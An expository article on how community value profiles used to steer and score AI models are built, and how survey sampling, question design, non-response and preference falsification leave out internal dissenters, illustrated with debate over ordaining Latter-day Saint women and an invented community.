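# How community value profiles for AI are built and whose internal voices they capture

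## What a community value profile is and who disagrees inside a community

A community value profile is a record of a group's values, used to steer an AI system or judge its answers. The group may be a country, a church, a profession or the users of a website. The profile is meant to let a model answer on the group's behalf, or at least in keeping with what its members think.

Community value profiles exist because companies sell the same chatbot to people who disagree about God, family and government, and somebody has to decide how it answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) sets this remark beside the objections of the anthropologist Webb Keane. He argues that anyone who treats religion as a source of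 principles to extract will favour scriptural traditions and distort those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Averaging opinions and extracting principles are different procedures, but both simplify a community's views, and members who disagree with the rest are the most likely to be left out.

Profiles come in four main forms. The most compressed is a point on a cultural map. Researchers reduce a country's survey answers to two scores and plot them, so that countries with similar answers sit close together. They can place models on the map too. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which five of OpenAI's GPT models showed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, regardless of the cultural setting specified in the prompt.

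An answer distribution, the share of a group that gives each possible answer, keeps more detail. The World Values Survey, a long-running programme that puts the same questions to people in many countries, includes a question about how often they attend religious services, with seven possible answers. In the survey data used in *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), the most popular answer drew 39% of people and one other answer drew 6%.

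A profile can also be a list of principles. AI developers call such a list a constitution when they use it to train a model's behaviour. Anthropic drew one up from public votes in its Collective Constitutional AI experiment. An invented example of a principle is "On questions of worship, cite the community's scriptures before outside authorities." Finally, a profile can be a set of ratings, in which people score or choose between alternative model answers. An invented row is "participant 212, woman, aged 58, gave answer A 80 points out of 100 and answer B 35". The PRISM dataset, covered in the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), links participants' profiles to their feedback in this way.

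Each form of profile leaves out different information. A single point on a map cannot show disagreement within the community. A distribution shows how many people hold each view but not why, while a list of principles may include reasons without showing how many people share them. Ratings stay closest to what individuals think, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that people cannot choose a viewpoint missing from the candidate answers.

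Builders use profiles to prompt, train and score models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) used only prompts. It had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer 101 questions under thirteen country conditions, and compared the results with the World Values Survey's distributions for those countries. Zhang and colleagues trained six models on survey answers. In scoring, a profile serves as the answer key. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, graded 46 models for the evangelical network Évangile 21 on theological reliability, ethics and knowledge of the Bible, among other things. They complained that models still give unhelpful pluralist answers by default to elementary questions of theology. An answer key like this has to favor one position wherever Christians differ, so a model that sided with the dissenting Christians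 would presumably lose marks.

### Who disagrees

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormon church, ordains boys and men to a lay priesthood from age 12. Women still could not hold it in August 2026 (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026). The dispute over this rule is a good test case because pollsters have measured it and the reformers have published their reasoning. The church also has a stake in how AI describes believers. Researchers at its university, Brigham Young, work with evangelical, Catholic and Jewish computer scientists in a consortium that evaluates how models treat faith (Church News, 2026). Gerrit W. Gong, one of the church's Twelve Apostles, has asked that AI portray "every individual of faith" accurately and respectfully (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints), which, taken literally, includes individuals who disagree with the apostles.

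An internal dissenter is a member of a community who rejects a view that prevails in it. In a 2011 survey by Pew Research Center (2013), 87% of US Mormons said that dedicated women should not be ordained, and the 11% who said that they should were internal dissenters on this question.

Pew found that 90% of Mormon women opposed women's ordination, compared with 84% of men, even though the rule excludes women. A profile builder who added more women to capture dissent would therefore have recorded slightly less of it. Women are a demographic subgroup, meaning people sorted by a trait such as age, sex or religion, and members of a subgroup may disagree among themselves as much as anyone else. Comparing subgroups is still useful. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) found that religious values divided Singapore's subgroups more than any other topic. But a gap between subgroups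 doesn't measure how many people dissent within each one.

Some dissenters keep quiet or stay away. A reformer is an internal dissenter who wants the community's norms to change. Ordain Women, a group the lawyer Kate Kelly organised in 2013, argues for change almost entirely from Mormon sources. Its central text is 2 Nephi 26:33, a Book of Mormon verse in which "male and female" are alike before God. The church itself has cited this verse as official teaching. The group also appeals to the 1842 minutes of the church's women's society, in which the founder, Joseph Smith, spoke of making the society a "kingdom of Priests". It appeals as well to the doctrine that God continues to reveal new things to church leaders, and asks those leaders to pray about the matter.

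This is immanent criticism, which criticizes a tradition by arguing from its own texts, values or practices. The philosopher Titus Stahl uses the term more narrowly. In *What is Immanent Critique?*, Stahl (2013) calls criticism external when its standard comes from outside the practice being criticized, and internal when it holds members to what they already say they believe. He reserves "immanent" for criticism that finds standards within a practice and uses them to challenge the members' self-understanding as well as their conduct. Ordain Women engages in internal criticism in Stahl's sense when it quotes an official statement on equality back at the church, and in immanent criticism when it asks members to re-envision priesthood as a power that transcends gender, and so to revise what they take priesthood to be. The broader definition above covers both, and it doesn't require that the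 reformers read their scriptures correctly or that most members accept the reading. Stahl grants that any theory of immanent critique still has to explain how a critic could find out which standards a practice contains.

Profile builders should record where a dissenter's argument comes from, partly because traditions often change through arguments from their own principles. Michael Walzer argued in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, lectures from 1985, that moral progress has less to do with new principles than with bringing previously excluded people under the old ones. When researchers asked Mormons directly, very few favoured ordaining women to the priesthood, but more than 67% of one group of respondents and 77% of another said they would support it if the church's leaders received a revelation allowing it, Religion News Service reported. Much of the majority's opposition seems to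 be deference to the present rule, so a profile that records only the opposition leaves out the condition under which many of the same people would accept women's ordination.

Critics who reject the tradition's authority differ from reformers, even when they give the same answer. Many have left the church. Among the 1,183 former members in the B. H. Roberts Foundation's *2023 Current and Former Latter-day Saint Survey* (2024), three in four had a negative view of the church as an institution and fewer than 8% expressed any interest in returning. Other critics are still members. In the same survey, about 81% of current members fell into a devout cluster and about 19% into a "selective" cluster, which leaned towards ordaining women. Only 31% of the selective cluster believed that the Book of Mormon is literal history, and on average the cluster was neutral on whether the church's president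 is God's representative. A yes-or-no question about ordaining women therefore cannot show whether a member who says yes thinks that scripture demands it or has stopped treating scripture as a guide.

People also move between these groups, sometimes against their will. A panel of church elders convicted Kelly of apostasy and excommunicated her in June 2014, as Time reported, and she later joined roughly 100 current and former Mormons at a mass resignation near the church's headquarters, according to Sojourners. A survey restricted to members would have counted her as a reformer in May 2014 but excluded her in July. The majority's views change too. Pew's figures are now fifteen years old, and the data scientist Alex Bass has since tentatively concluded that a growing number of active US members hold less than orthodox views, as reported in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Active Latter-day Saints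 increasingly abandoning orthodox views* (2025).

### The example community

None of these surveys reports how many Mormons favour ordination on scriptural grounds, a number needed to follow reformers through the making of a profile. The example below therefore uses an invented community of one million adults, with invented numbers for how they divide on whether women may lead public worship.

| Position in the example community | Share | Adults |
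|---|---|---|
| No | 70% | 700,000 |
| Unsure | 15% | 150,000 |
| Yes, arguing from the tradition's own texts | 10% | 100,000 |
| Yes, rejecting the tradition's authority | 5% | 50,000 |

The 150,000 who say yes are all internal dissenters. Two thirds are reformers who practise immanent criticism, and the other third are critics who still belong to the community but no longer accept the tradition as a guide.

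The answer distribution in this example is 70% no, 15% unsure and 15% yes, with the two kinds of yes already merged. The mode, or modal answer, is the most common answer, here "no". To calculate a mean, we have to turn the answers into numbers. If no is 1, unsure is 2 and yes is 3, the mean is 0.70 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.45, a value between "no" and "unsure" that none of the million people gave.

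Surveys question a sample of a community rather than all million members. In a random sample, every member has a known chance of being selected, and chance alone keeps the sample close to the whole. A simple random sample of 1,000 adults from the example community would include about 100 reformers, and 19 out of 20 such samples would include between roughly 80 and 120. A large sample does not make up for a lack of random selection. *Not Before Jesus Comes, If Ever* (Cragun, Phillips and Nielsen, 2023) analysed answers from 49,568 church members, nearly fifty times as many people as Pew had questioned, but they had found the survey through a link on Facebook, blogs and forums and chosen to take part. Such a sample can show what very many members think, but not what share of all members think it, because people who frequent Mormon websites may differ from those who don't.

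A language model produces text using billions of internal numbers that it acquires in training. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that adjusts those numbers on a smaller set of examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the survey answers of 20 people from each country. In preference training, people instead pick the better of two model answers, a program learns to predict their picks, and further training pushes the model towards answers that the program scores highly. (Some methods skip the separate program and train on the picks directly.) According to *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), methods of this kind assume that a model should fit the "average" human preference, so they treat disagreement between people as noise. Suppose the whole example community compared an answer that permits women to lead worship with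 one that forbids it, and the unsure split evenly. The forbidding answer would win 77.5% of the comparisons, and the tally would not show whether a vote for the other answer reflected a reformer's view or was a mistake.

### Three targets, and what each does to a minority

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build models that serve people with differing values without fitting everyone to one average. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three possible targets for such a model, and the reformers in the example community fare very differently under each.

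A steerable model is given a question and an attribute, such as a culture or a school of thought, and should produce a response that faithfully reflects that attribute. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use of steerability. If the attribute is "member of the example community", the safest reply is "no", which leaves out the minority's view. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warned that attributes that are too broad risk "flattening" the people they stand for by losing real differences of opinion among them. Steering the model to "reformer within the example community" avoids this, but only if someone has recorded that reformers exist and what they argue.

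Matching a population's distribution gives minority views some room, because the model should give each answer as often as the group does. In symbols, P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where x is the question, y an answer, g the group, and M and H stand for model and humans. Out of 1,000 replies about women leading worship, about 150 would be yes. However, a person who asks only once has an 85% chance of getting another answer, and the distributions would still match even if all 150 yes replies used the arguments of people who reject the tradition. The usual scores can also look good when a minority answer is missing. Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the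 model never gives the answer held by 10% of the group, which is the reformers' share of the example community.

Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the span of acceptable opinion, is the target of presenting all the reasonable answers to a question rather than picking one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do this. Overton pluralism is the most promising target for a minority, because a view has to count as reasonable but doesn't have to be common to be included. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree, and suggest that builders could set a minimum level of support. A 12% minimum would include the view of the 15% in the example community who say yes. But if the builder separates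 the two kinds of yes, held by 10% and 5%, neither meets the minimum, so describing the dissenters more exactly leads to their exclusion. Too low a minimum creates false balance, in which a fringe view appears equal to a common one.

Whose range of views the model presents matters as much as where the minimum is set. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by target and by whose opinions defined success. They found four that aimed for the range of reasonable answers, all for a whole population rather than a named country or subgroup. A model built like those four might well present the example community's "no" as one of humanity's many reasonable views without mentioning that 150,000 of the community's members say yes.

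## Deciding who belongs to the community and whom to survey

Before a researcher can survey a community, somebody has to decide who belongs to it, and that decision alone can change the result. Suppose the leaders of the example community expel the 50,000 members who say that women may lead public worship but reject the tradition's authority. If the researcher then counts only the members the leaders recognise, 950,000 remain. The share who say yes falls from 15% to 10.5%, and the share who say no rises from 70% to 73.7%.

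A survey of everyone who calls themselves a member would include expelled people who still identify with the community, while one of everyone raised in it would include people who left decades ago and no longer care how it worships. Some former members left over the rule in dispute, so their views are relevant, but a model that answers on behalf of believers shouldn't treat them as believers. It is probably best to survey them too and report their answers separately.

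### The country as the community

Most survey-based work on AI avoids deciding who belongs to a community by treating a country as one. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, point out that earlier studies comparing models with survey answers mostly defined their populations by national or cultural borders. This is convenient because the large surveys sample country by country, but many communities are smaller than a country or cross several.

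If the example community were in a country of 50 million adults, its million members would be 2% of the population. A random national sample of 1,200 adults would include about 24 members, two or three of them reformers. A sample of the same size from the community alone would include about 120 reformers.

A national profile can also make dissent look like conformity. If most people in a country have no objection to women leading worship, a reformer who supports it against most of her religious community agrees with the national majority. The profile would include her answer but not show that it was dissent. The same happens with regional and political minorities when their members disagree about something the rest of the country settled long ago.

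People who leave a country are no longer part of its survey population. The World Values Survey covers adults who have lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. This includes fairly recent immigrants, but a dissident who flees Iran for Germany is counted among Germany's roughly 70 million adults instead of the Iranian public. If the people who flee are more critical of prevailing norms than those who stay, a country that drives out its critics will look more united afterwards.

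The private-household rule also leaves out prisoners and, ordinarily, monks and nuns who live in monasteries. Argentina's team was stricter, interviewing only citizens and excluding residents of prisons and hospitals, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Argentina*. National samples include people who have left a faith but still live in the country, but a religious profile built only from respondents who currently profess that religion excludes them.

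A national profile loses more when people within the country differ more. In the classic estimate, which Wightman and colleagues cite, Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them. This can hold even when countries differ plainly. For example, 40% of people in one country might agree with a statement, compared with 60% in another country of equal size. With agreement scored as 1 and disagreement as 0, the variance across everyone is 0.25. The gap between the countries contributes 0.01, or 4%, and disagreement within them contributes the other 96%.

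Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues replied in 2021 that nations are still powerful cultural units, with more influence than demographic differences or a shared religion. The two positions can both be true, since a country's average can differ reliably from its neighbour's and still predict any one citizen's values poorly.

Wightman and colleagues tested how well nationality predicts the match between a person's survey answers and those of AI models. They used answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, collected by the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024, and put the same questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. To score the match on each question, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the model's usual answer by the number of options, then subtracted the result from 1. They averaged these scores for each person and checked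 how well the person's country, or a set of 15 social traits such as education, income and religion, predicted the average.

Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation, depending on the model, which was roughly as much as all 15 traits together, or more. The gap between Swedes, whom the models matched best, and Bulgarians, whom they matched worst, was 0.09. The widest gap within any social trait was 0.05, between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Adjusting the samples so that every country had the same social make-up barely narrowed the national differences. But on a subset of 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less for most of the models.

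These results justify paying attention to countries, but they measure people's agreement with models rather than with each other. If a model answers 3 on a five-point question, people who answer 1 and 5 both score 0.6, and the method treats them as equally well served. Country and the 15 traits together also explained at most 43% of the variation for any model. Some of the remainder is presumably noise, but some must come from people who share a country, a religion and a level of education and still disagree. Wightman and colleagues themselves warn that people who hold a minority view may share no characteristic that standard categories cover, and this is often true of internal dissenters.

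### How the large surveys choose respondents

Much of the survey data behind national profiles comes from the World Values Survey's seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. An eighth began in January 2024, and its organisers planned to finish in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. The Pew Research Center surveys fewer countries at a time but returns to many of them often. Its *International Surveys* (2021) sets out the center's general rules, and its *Survey Mode and Sample Design* explains how interviewers find people.

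| | World Values Survey, seventh wave | Pew's international surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults in private households, resident for six months | Adults living outside institutions |
| Minimum sample | Effective size of 1,000 to 1,500, depending on the country | Usually 1,000 interviews |
| Interviews | Mostly face to face; web, post or telephone in some countries | Face to face or by telephone; standing panels in the US and Australia |
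| Attempts to reach a person | Three visits in Myanmar, four mailings in New Zealand | Usually up to three visits, or five to seven calls |
| Weighting | Varies; region, sex and urban or rural residence in Myanmar | Chance of selection, then traits such as gender, age and education |

In a face-to-face survey, Pew Research Center first selects large areas at random, then smaller areas within them, down to a city block or village. An interviewer there visits addresses from a register, or walks a set route and knocks at, say, every fifth home, and then picks one adult in the household at random. Because neighbours tend to resemble one another, clustered interviews provide less information than the same number spread across the country. Statisticians express the loss from clustering and weighting as a design effect, and dividing the number of interviews by it gives the effective sample size.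 In Pew's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025), the Italian survey has 1,007 interviews and a design effect of 2.18, so it is about as precise as a simple random sample of 462 people. The Indian survey has 3,545 interviews and an effective sample size of about 1,108.

Interviewers can't reach every part of a country. Pew's 2025 survey of Nigeria left out Borno, Yobe and Adamawa states for security reasons, and its survey of Israel left out East Jerusalem. In India it omitted, among other places, Nagaland, Mizoram and Meghalaya, the three states with Christian majorities. A profile of Indian Christians built from that survey would therefore cover only Christians who are a minority in their state.

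The World Values Survey has similar gaps. Its 2018 survey of China omitted Tibet and Xinjiang but covered areas with 98% of the country's adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2023). The missing 2% includes most Tibetans in Tibet's own region and nearly all Uyghurs. In South Korea, the surveyors skipped Jeju Island because it has less than 1% of the population, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*. In Lebanon, they had a list of 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households, and the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Lebanon* places the gaps in Beirut's southern suburbs and a former security zone in the south. These omissions do little harm to a national average, which is why survey organisations tolerate them, but they do far more harm to a profile of the people who live in the omitted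 areas.

Language can also exclude people from a survey. National teams must translate the World Values Survey's questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks, so they don't have to translate it for a linguistic minority of 10%.

Myanmar's survey in early 2020 combined several of these problems. The World Values Survey's *Wave 7* report on the country records that the team excluded Kachin, Kayah and Chin states at the outset, because of fighting or small populations, and dropped Rakhine near the end of fieldwork because of war. The team had the questionnaire translated only into Burmese. Interviewers began their routes at a school, a pagoda, or the village head's office or home, and visited every third household. They completed 1,200 interviews from 1,692 attempts, a response rate of 70.9%, or 78.9% excluding the 171 households where nobody was eligible. When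 someone refused, the interviewers replaced them with a person from another household.

Replacement of this kind keeps the sample at its planned size by filling it with people willing to talk. The World Values Survey's instructions for an earlier wave forbade it wherever the whole sample was drawn at random. The team that surveyed Iran in 2000 went further than Myanmar's. According to the World Values Survey (2021) record, the team replaced refusers with people of "the same qualities" and did not count the refusals, so no one can calculate how many Iranians declined.

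### The arithmetic of small groups

Even a perfect random sample can miss a small group entirely. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, the chance that a sample of *n* people contains none of its members is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group of 0.25% and a sample of 1,200, this is 0.9975¹²⁰⁰, or about 5%. In the invented country of 50 million, the 50,000 members of the example community who say yes while rejecting the tradition's authority are 0.1% of adults, so about 30% of national surveys of that size would include none of them. The 100,000 reformers are 0.2%, and about 9% of such surveys would miss them all.

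A larger sample is less likely to miss small groups. *Tracking the Pulse of the People* reports that South Africa's team for the eighth wave of the World Values Survey interviewed roughly three times the usual number of people because of the country's diversity. Tripling a sample from 1,200 to 3,600 cuts the chance of missing a 0.1% group from 30% to under 3%. Model builders sometimes use much smaller samples. Zhang and colleagues used 20 people per country in their fine-tuning, and a random draw of that size has a 67% chance of including nobody who holds a given opinion held by 2% of the population.

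National surveys can show that a small dissenting opinion exists, but researchers can learn very little from them about the people who hold it. An opinion held by 2% of people would turn up in about 24 of 1,200 interviews. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,200), or about 0.8 percentage points, so a result of 2% is compatible with a true share of 1.2% to 2.8%. With Italy's effective sample of 462, the range widens to between 0.7% and 3.3%. If about half of the 24 people argued from scripture, the margin of error on that share would be about 20 percentage points either way.

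Surveyors can select extra people from a small group, as Pew Research Center did when it chose every Jewish, Muslim and Asian member of its US panel for one survey. But they must be able to identify the group's members beforehand, and no address register records who is a reformer.

### When dissenters respond less

So far the calculations have assumed that everyone selected takes part. Suppose instead that a researcher samples the example community at random, but those who would say yes respond at half the rate of everyone else. Their share of the completed interviews is then 0.15 × 0.5 divided by (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85), or 8.1%. In 1,200 completed interviews, there would be 97 of them instead of 180, and 65 reformers among them instead of 120. Interviewing more people would only bring the estimate closer to 8.1%. The published margin of error for 1,200 interviews would be about 1.5 points,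 far too small to include the true figure of 15%.

Survey organisations try to correct for uneven response by weighting. They compare the sample with a census and count people from under-represented groups more heavily. Whether this works depends on why people didn't respond. Suppose half the example community is under 40, and 25% of the younger half and 5% of the older half would say yes, which gives the same 15% overall as before. If younger people respond at half the rate of older people, whatever their opinion, the raw survey shows 11.7% saying yes. Counting each younger respondent as 1.5 people and each older one as 0.75 brings the figure back to 15%.

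Now suppose that age makes no difference to response, but people who would say yes respond at half the rate in both age groups. The raw figure is 8.1%, and weighting by age raises it only to 8.4%, because within each age group the extra weight goes to respondents who are unlike the missing people. The weighted sample would match the census on age but still understate the share of dissenters by almost half.

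Demographic weighting can correct for non-response only when respondents and non-respondents with the same measured traits hold, on average, the same opinions. This is unlikely to be true of internal dissent, which divides people who are otherwise alike. Weighting by opinion would work, but nobody has a census of opinions. Surveys often don't even weight by religion. Pew Research Center, for example, weighted its 2025 Indian sample by gender, age, education, region and type of settlement, but not by religion.

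No one seems to have measured directly whether internal dissenters respond to surveys less than other members of their communities. This is hard to do because a researcher would need the opinions of people who declined to give them. Response rates are low enough that such a bias could be large. In Innovations for Poverty Action's *Methods Note*, they were typically below 60% and as low as 7% for random telephone surveys in nine countries. Most nonrespondents didn't pick up or refused before the interview began, so they can hardly have been objecting to particular questions. That is mildly reassuring, but people who distrust institutions in general may well hang up sooner.

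In some places there are more specific reasons to refuse. Before an earlier World Values Survey in Rwanda, the organisers told local leaders in each sampled area about the research, and a resident at odds with those leaders might have preferred not to be seen taking part. (Separately, dissenters who do take part may conceal their opinions.) Reformers, on the other hand, may be unusually eager to take part. If those who would answer yes responded at one and a half times the rate of everyone else, their share in the example community's survey would rise to 20.9%.

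One inexpensive check would be to compare people who answer at once with those who answer only after several reminders, assuming that reluctant respondents resemble non-respondents. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zeland* describes a postal survey with up to four mailings, which would allow this comparison if the team recorded when each reply arrived. Without such a check, a profile builder could at least publish a range. If 15% of a community's survey respondents dissent, and dissenters may respond at between half and one and a half times the rate of others, the true share of dissenters in the community could be as high as 26.1% or as low as 10.5%, before allowing for sampling error.

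## Asking questions that dissenters can and will answer

A dissenter's views can be missing from the results even if she agrees to an interview. The interviewer may never raise the subject on which she dissents. If it does come up, the answer options may group her with people she disagrees with, and she may decide that telling a stranger the truth isn't worth the risk.

### Questions left out of the questionnaire

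The World Values Survey's national teams share a core questionnaire, but they don't always ask all of it. For Egypt in 2018, the survey's *Survey Methodology Report* lists 36 items that the team left out and gives one reason for all of them: "Sensitive for security reasons or for cultural reasons". In the master questionnaire, these include questions about belief in God, whether the respondent's own religion is the only acceptable one, and whether homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex and sex before marriage are ever justifiable. The team also left out questions about confidence in the army, police, courts and government, several questions about corruption, and one about whether army rule is a good way to govern.

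The Egyptian survey kept some closely related questions. According to the variable list of the World Values Survey (2023) data file, Egyptians said how important God was in their lives, whether they believed in heaven and hell, and whether divorce and abortion were justifiable. An Egyptian atheist could therefore hint strongly at her views, but no interviewer asked her directly whether she believed in God. The survey also asked Egyptians whether they trusted parliament, but not whether they trusted the army.

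Which questions a team omits depends on its own judgement as well as on how conservative the country is. The World Values Survey (2023) file for Jordan shows that its team asked about homosexuality in the same year, and Iran's team asked 1,499 people about it in 2020. Teams in democracies also omit questions. In an earlier wave, Japan's team dropped ten questions as "connected with human rights" and another because "Japan is a racially homogeneous nation", which assumes there are no minorities to ask.

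Governments sometimes decide which questions researchers can ask. In 2021 and 2022 the Arab Barometer, a research network based at Princeton University, surveyed ten countries and needed some form of state approval in all but Lebanon and Tunisia. Middle East Eye's *Egyptians prevented from answering questions on democracy in Arab World Survey* reports that there are no results from Egypt on the weaknesses of democracy, dawn prayer, daily reading of the Quran or foreign leaders. Mauritania's authorities wanted the researchers to change or remove questions about racial discrimination, and there are no results from Mauritania on that topic. The network's director, Michael Robbins, said that no survey was worth a life and that he didn't want to endanger his teams.

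Pew drops questions for similar reasons. Before its study of Muslims in 39 countries, it tested the questionnaire in each country. Interviewers in Afghanistan, Uzbekistan and Morocco judged some questions about sexual conduct too sensitive, so Pew removed or reworded them there, according to Pew Research Center's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Report*. It did no interviews in Saudi Arabia, India or China because it did not think it could ask people there about religion safely and reliably.

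A withheld question is at least easy to detect, because it leaves a gap in the data. But profile builders can make the loss worse when they handle that gap. To compare countries, they may keep only the questions that every team asked, which discards what Jordanians said about homosexuality because the Egyptian team left that question out. If they instead estimate the missing Egyptian answers from people who resemble Egyptians on other questions, any Egyptian dissent the profile shows on homosexuality will be a statistical guess.

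### One answer for opposite reasons

A closed question offers a fixed set of answers, which is why the example community's reformers and critics end up under the same "yes".

Majorities also contain differences of this kind. In Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims*, overwhelming percentages of Muslims in many countries wanted sharia, or Islamic law, to be the law of the land. But many of them wanted it applied only to Muslims, and fewer people supported whipping or cutting off hands than supported religious law in family and property disputes. A model given only the first result could easily attribute to the whole majority a position that only part of it holds.

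Adding a second closed question often reveals many of the differences between respondents that a single question misses. For *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion*, Maleki and Tamimi Arab (2020) surveyed Iranians online, asking whether they believed in wearing the hijab and, separately, whether the law should require it. About 72% opposed the legal requirement, while 58% did not believe in the hijab at all. So at least 14% opposed the law without rejecting the practice, and a question about the law alone would not have distinguished them from opponents who rejected both.

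Researchers can do something similar with existing data by comparing each person's answers to different questions. Egypt's team asked people how important God was to them and whether men make better political leaders than women. A profile builder could count the Egyptians who call God very important but disagree that men make better leaders. That would identify devout dissenters but wouldn't show whether their reasons come from the Quran.

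Open-ended questions can bring out those reasons, and can also turn up others that the researcher hadn't thought of. Someone listing possible reasons for ordaining Mormon women might include scripture and equality but forget continuing revelation, which Ordain Women also appeals to.

Open-ended questions have considerable drawbacks. Interviewers must record the answers, translators may have to work on them, and ideally two people sort them into categories independently, because one may treat a remark about "what God intended" as an argument from scripture and the other may not. Articulate people supply more material than hesitant ones. In a small community, a distinctive argument can also reveal who made it.

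Many people skip open-ended questions. In a follow-up phone survey for *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), Saudi husbands could describe their wives' exact occupations in their own words, but only a small share did. That was an easy factual question, and people may be even less willing to explain a religious disagreement. The setting probably makes a difference. IranPoll, a polling company based in Canada, lists longer and richer answers to open-ended questions among the advantages of its online surveys.

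In the previous section's survey of the example community, dissenters responded at half the usual rate, and 97 of the 1,200 respondents (8.1%) favoured women leading worship. If 40% of those 97 gave a reason, the researcher would have 39 answers, and the estimated share of dissenters who argue from scripture would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

A cheaper approach is to put the open question to a few dozen people in a pilot study and turn their reasons into a closed follow-up, with room for "another reason". In the example community, everyone who said yes would then choose between "our own texts support it", "our texts shouldn't decide this" and whatever else came up in the pilot. This would separate the 65 reformers from the 32 critics, provided that they answered honestly. (AI developers face the same trade-off when they ask people to explain their ratings of model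 answers.)

### Why dissenters hide their views

The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification for expressing a preference other than one's own because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that a person deciding what to say considers the outcome she wants, how others will treat her for her answer, and the discomfort of misrepresenting herself. Her answer alone seldom changes the outcome, so she mostly weighs that discomfort against the social penalty for honesty. The penalty shrinks as more people speak out, and people differ in how many others must do so before they will join.

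Kuran illustrated this in a 1991 article with a group of ten people. One always speaks out. Two more will speak out once two people have, the fourth is waiting for three, the fifth for four, and so on up to the ninth, who is waiting for eight. The tenth never speaks out. At first, only one person does. But if one of the two people waiting for two others becomes slightly bolder and needs only one, she speaks out, and the rest follow in turn until nine of the ten have done so. Hardly anyone's private opinion has changed, yet a survey of public statements would have found 10% opposition before and 90% after. An AI model trained on the first survey would be badly out of date.

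Even in an interview, dissenters may hold back because relatives are listening or because they suspect that the interviewer works for the state. The World Values Survey's data file for Egypt has a variable for the privacy of the interview, so a profile builder could check whether people dissented more when nobody else was in the room. Some dissenters who are unwilling to lie will say "don't know", and profile builders may later delete those answers.

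Suppose that one in three of the dissenters whom interviewers reach in the example community hides their view by answering "no". The recorded share of dissenters then falls from 8.1% to 5.4%, or 65 people in 1,200, and the recorded share of "no" answers rises to 78.4%, although the true figure is 70%. Interviewers also can't tell from the result which dissenters hid their view. The 65 who remain would all be reformers if only critics of the tradition had hidden, but only about half would be if only reformers had.

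### Counting hidden views with a list experiment

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without revealing whether any particular person holds it. In the example community it would work like this, again with invented numbers:

1. The researcher divides 1,200 respondents at random into two groups of 600.
2. People in the first group read three statements that members argue about but aren't ashamed to support: worship should start earlier, the community should open a school, and members should give more to charity. Each person reports only how many of the three she agrees with. The average is 1.600.
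3. People in the second group read the same three statements and a fourth, "Women may lead public worship". Someone who agrees with this and with the school answers "two", and the interviewer cannot tell which two she means. The average is 1.681.
4. Because chance alone decided who went into which group, the two groups should agree with the first three statements about equally often. The researcher therefore attributes the difference of 0.081 to the fourth statement and estimates that 8.1% agree with it.

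The method recovers the concealed third, but only on average. People's answers to the harmless statements vary enough to obscure a small minority. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error on the 8.1% estimate is about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for a direct question that yields 5.4%. Reducing the margin to 2.7 points, the gap between the two estimates, would require roughly 13,500 respondents.

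The count also fails to hide the view of a person who agrees with all four statements, since answering "four" reveals that she holds it. Researchers therefore try to choose statements that few people would accept together. Because researchers don't learn who holds the view, they can't ask those people for their reasons or put their answers into a dataset that needs one row per person.

### When the hidden view belongs to the majority

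Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment to check a study of Saudi men, in which the concealed view turned out to be the common one. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35, all with at least some college education, to a hotel in Riyadh in 17 sessions. The men in each session came from one part of the city, and the average participant knew 15 of the 29 others. Every other chair faced backwards so that nobody could see his neighbour's phone. The researchers stored the answers with only the last three digits of each man's phone number.

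In this setting, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many others in the session had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% guessed too low. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe most others hold the opposite one.

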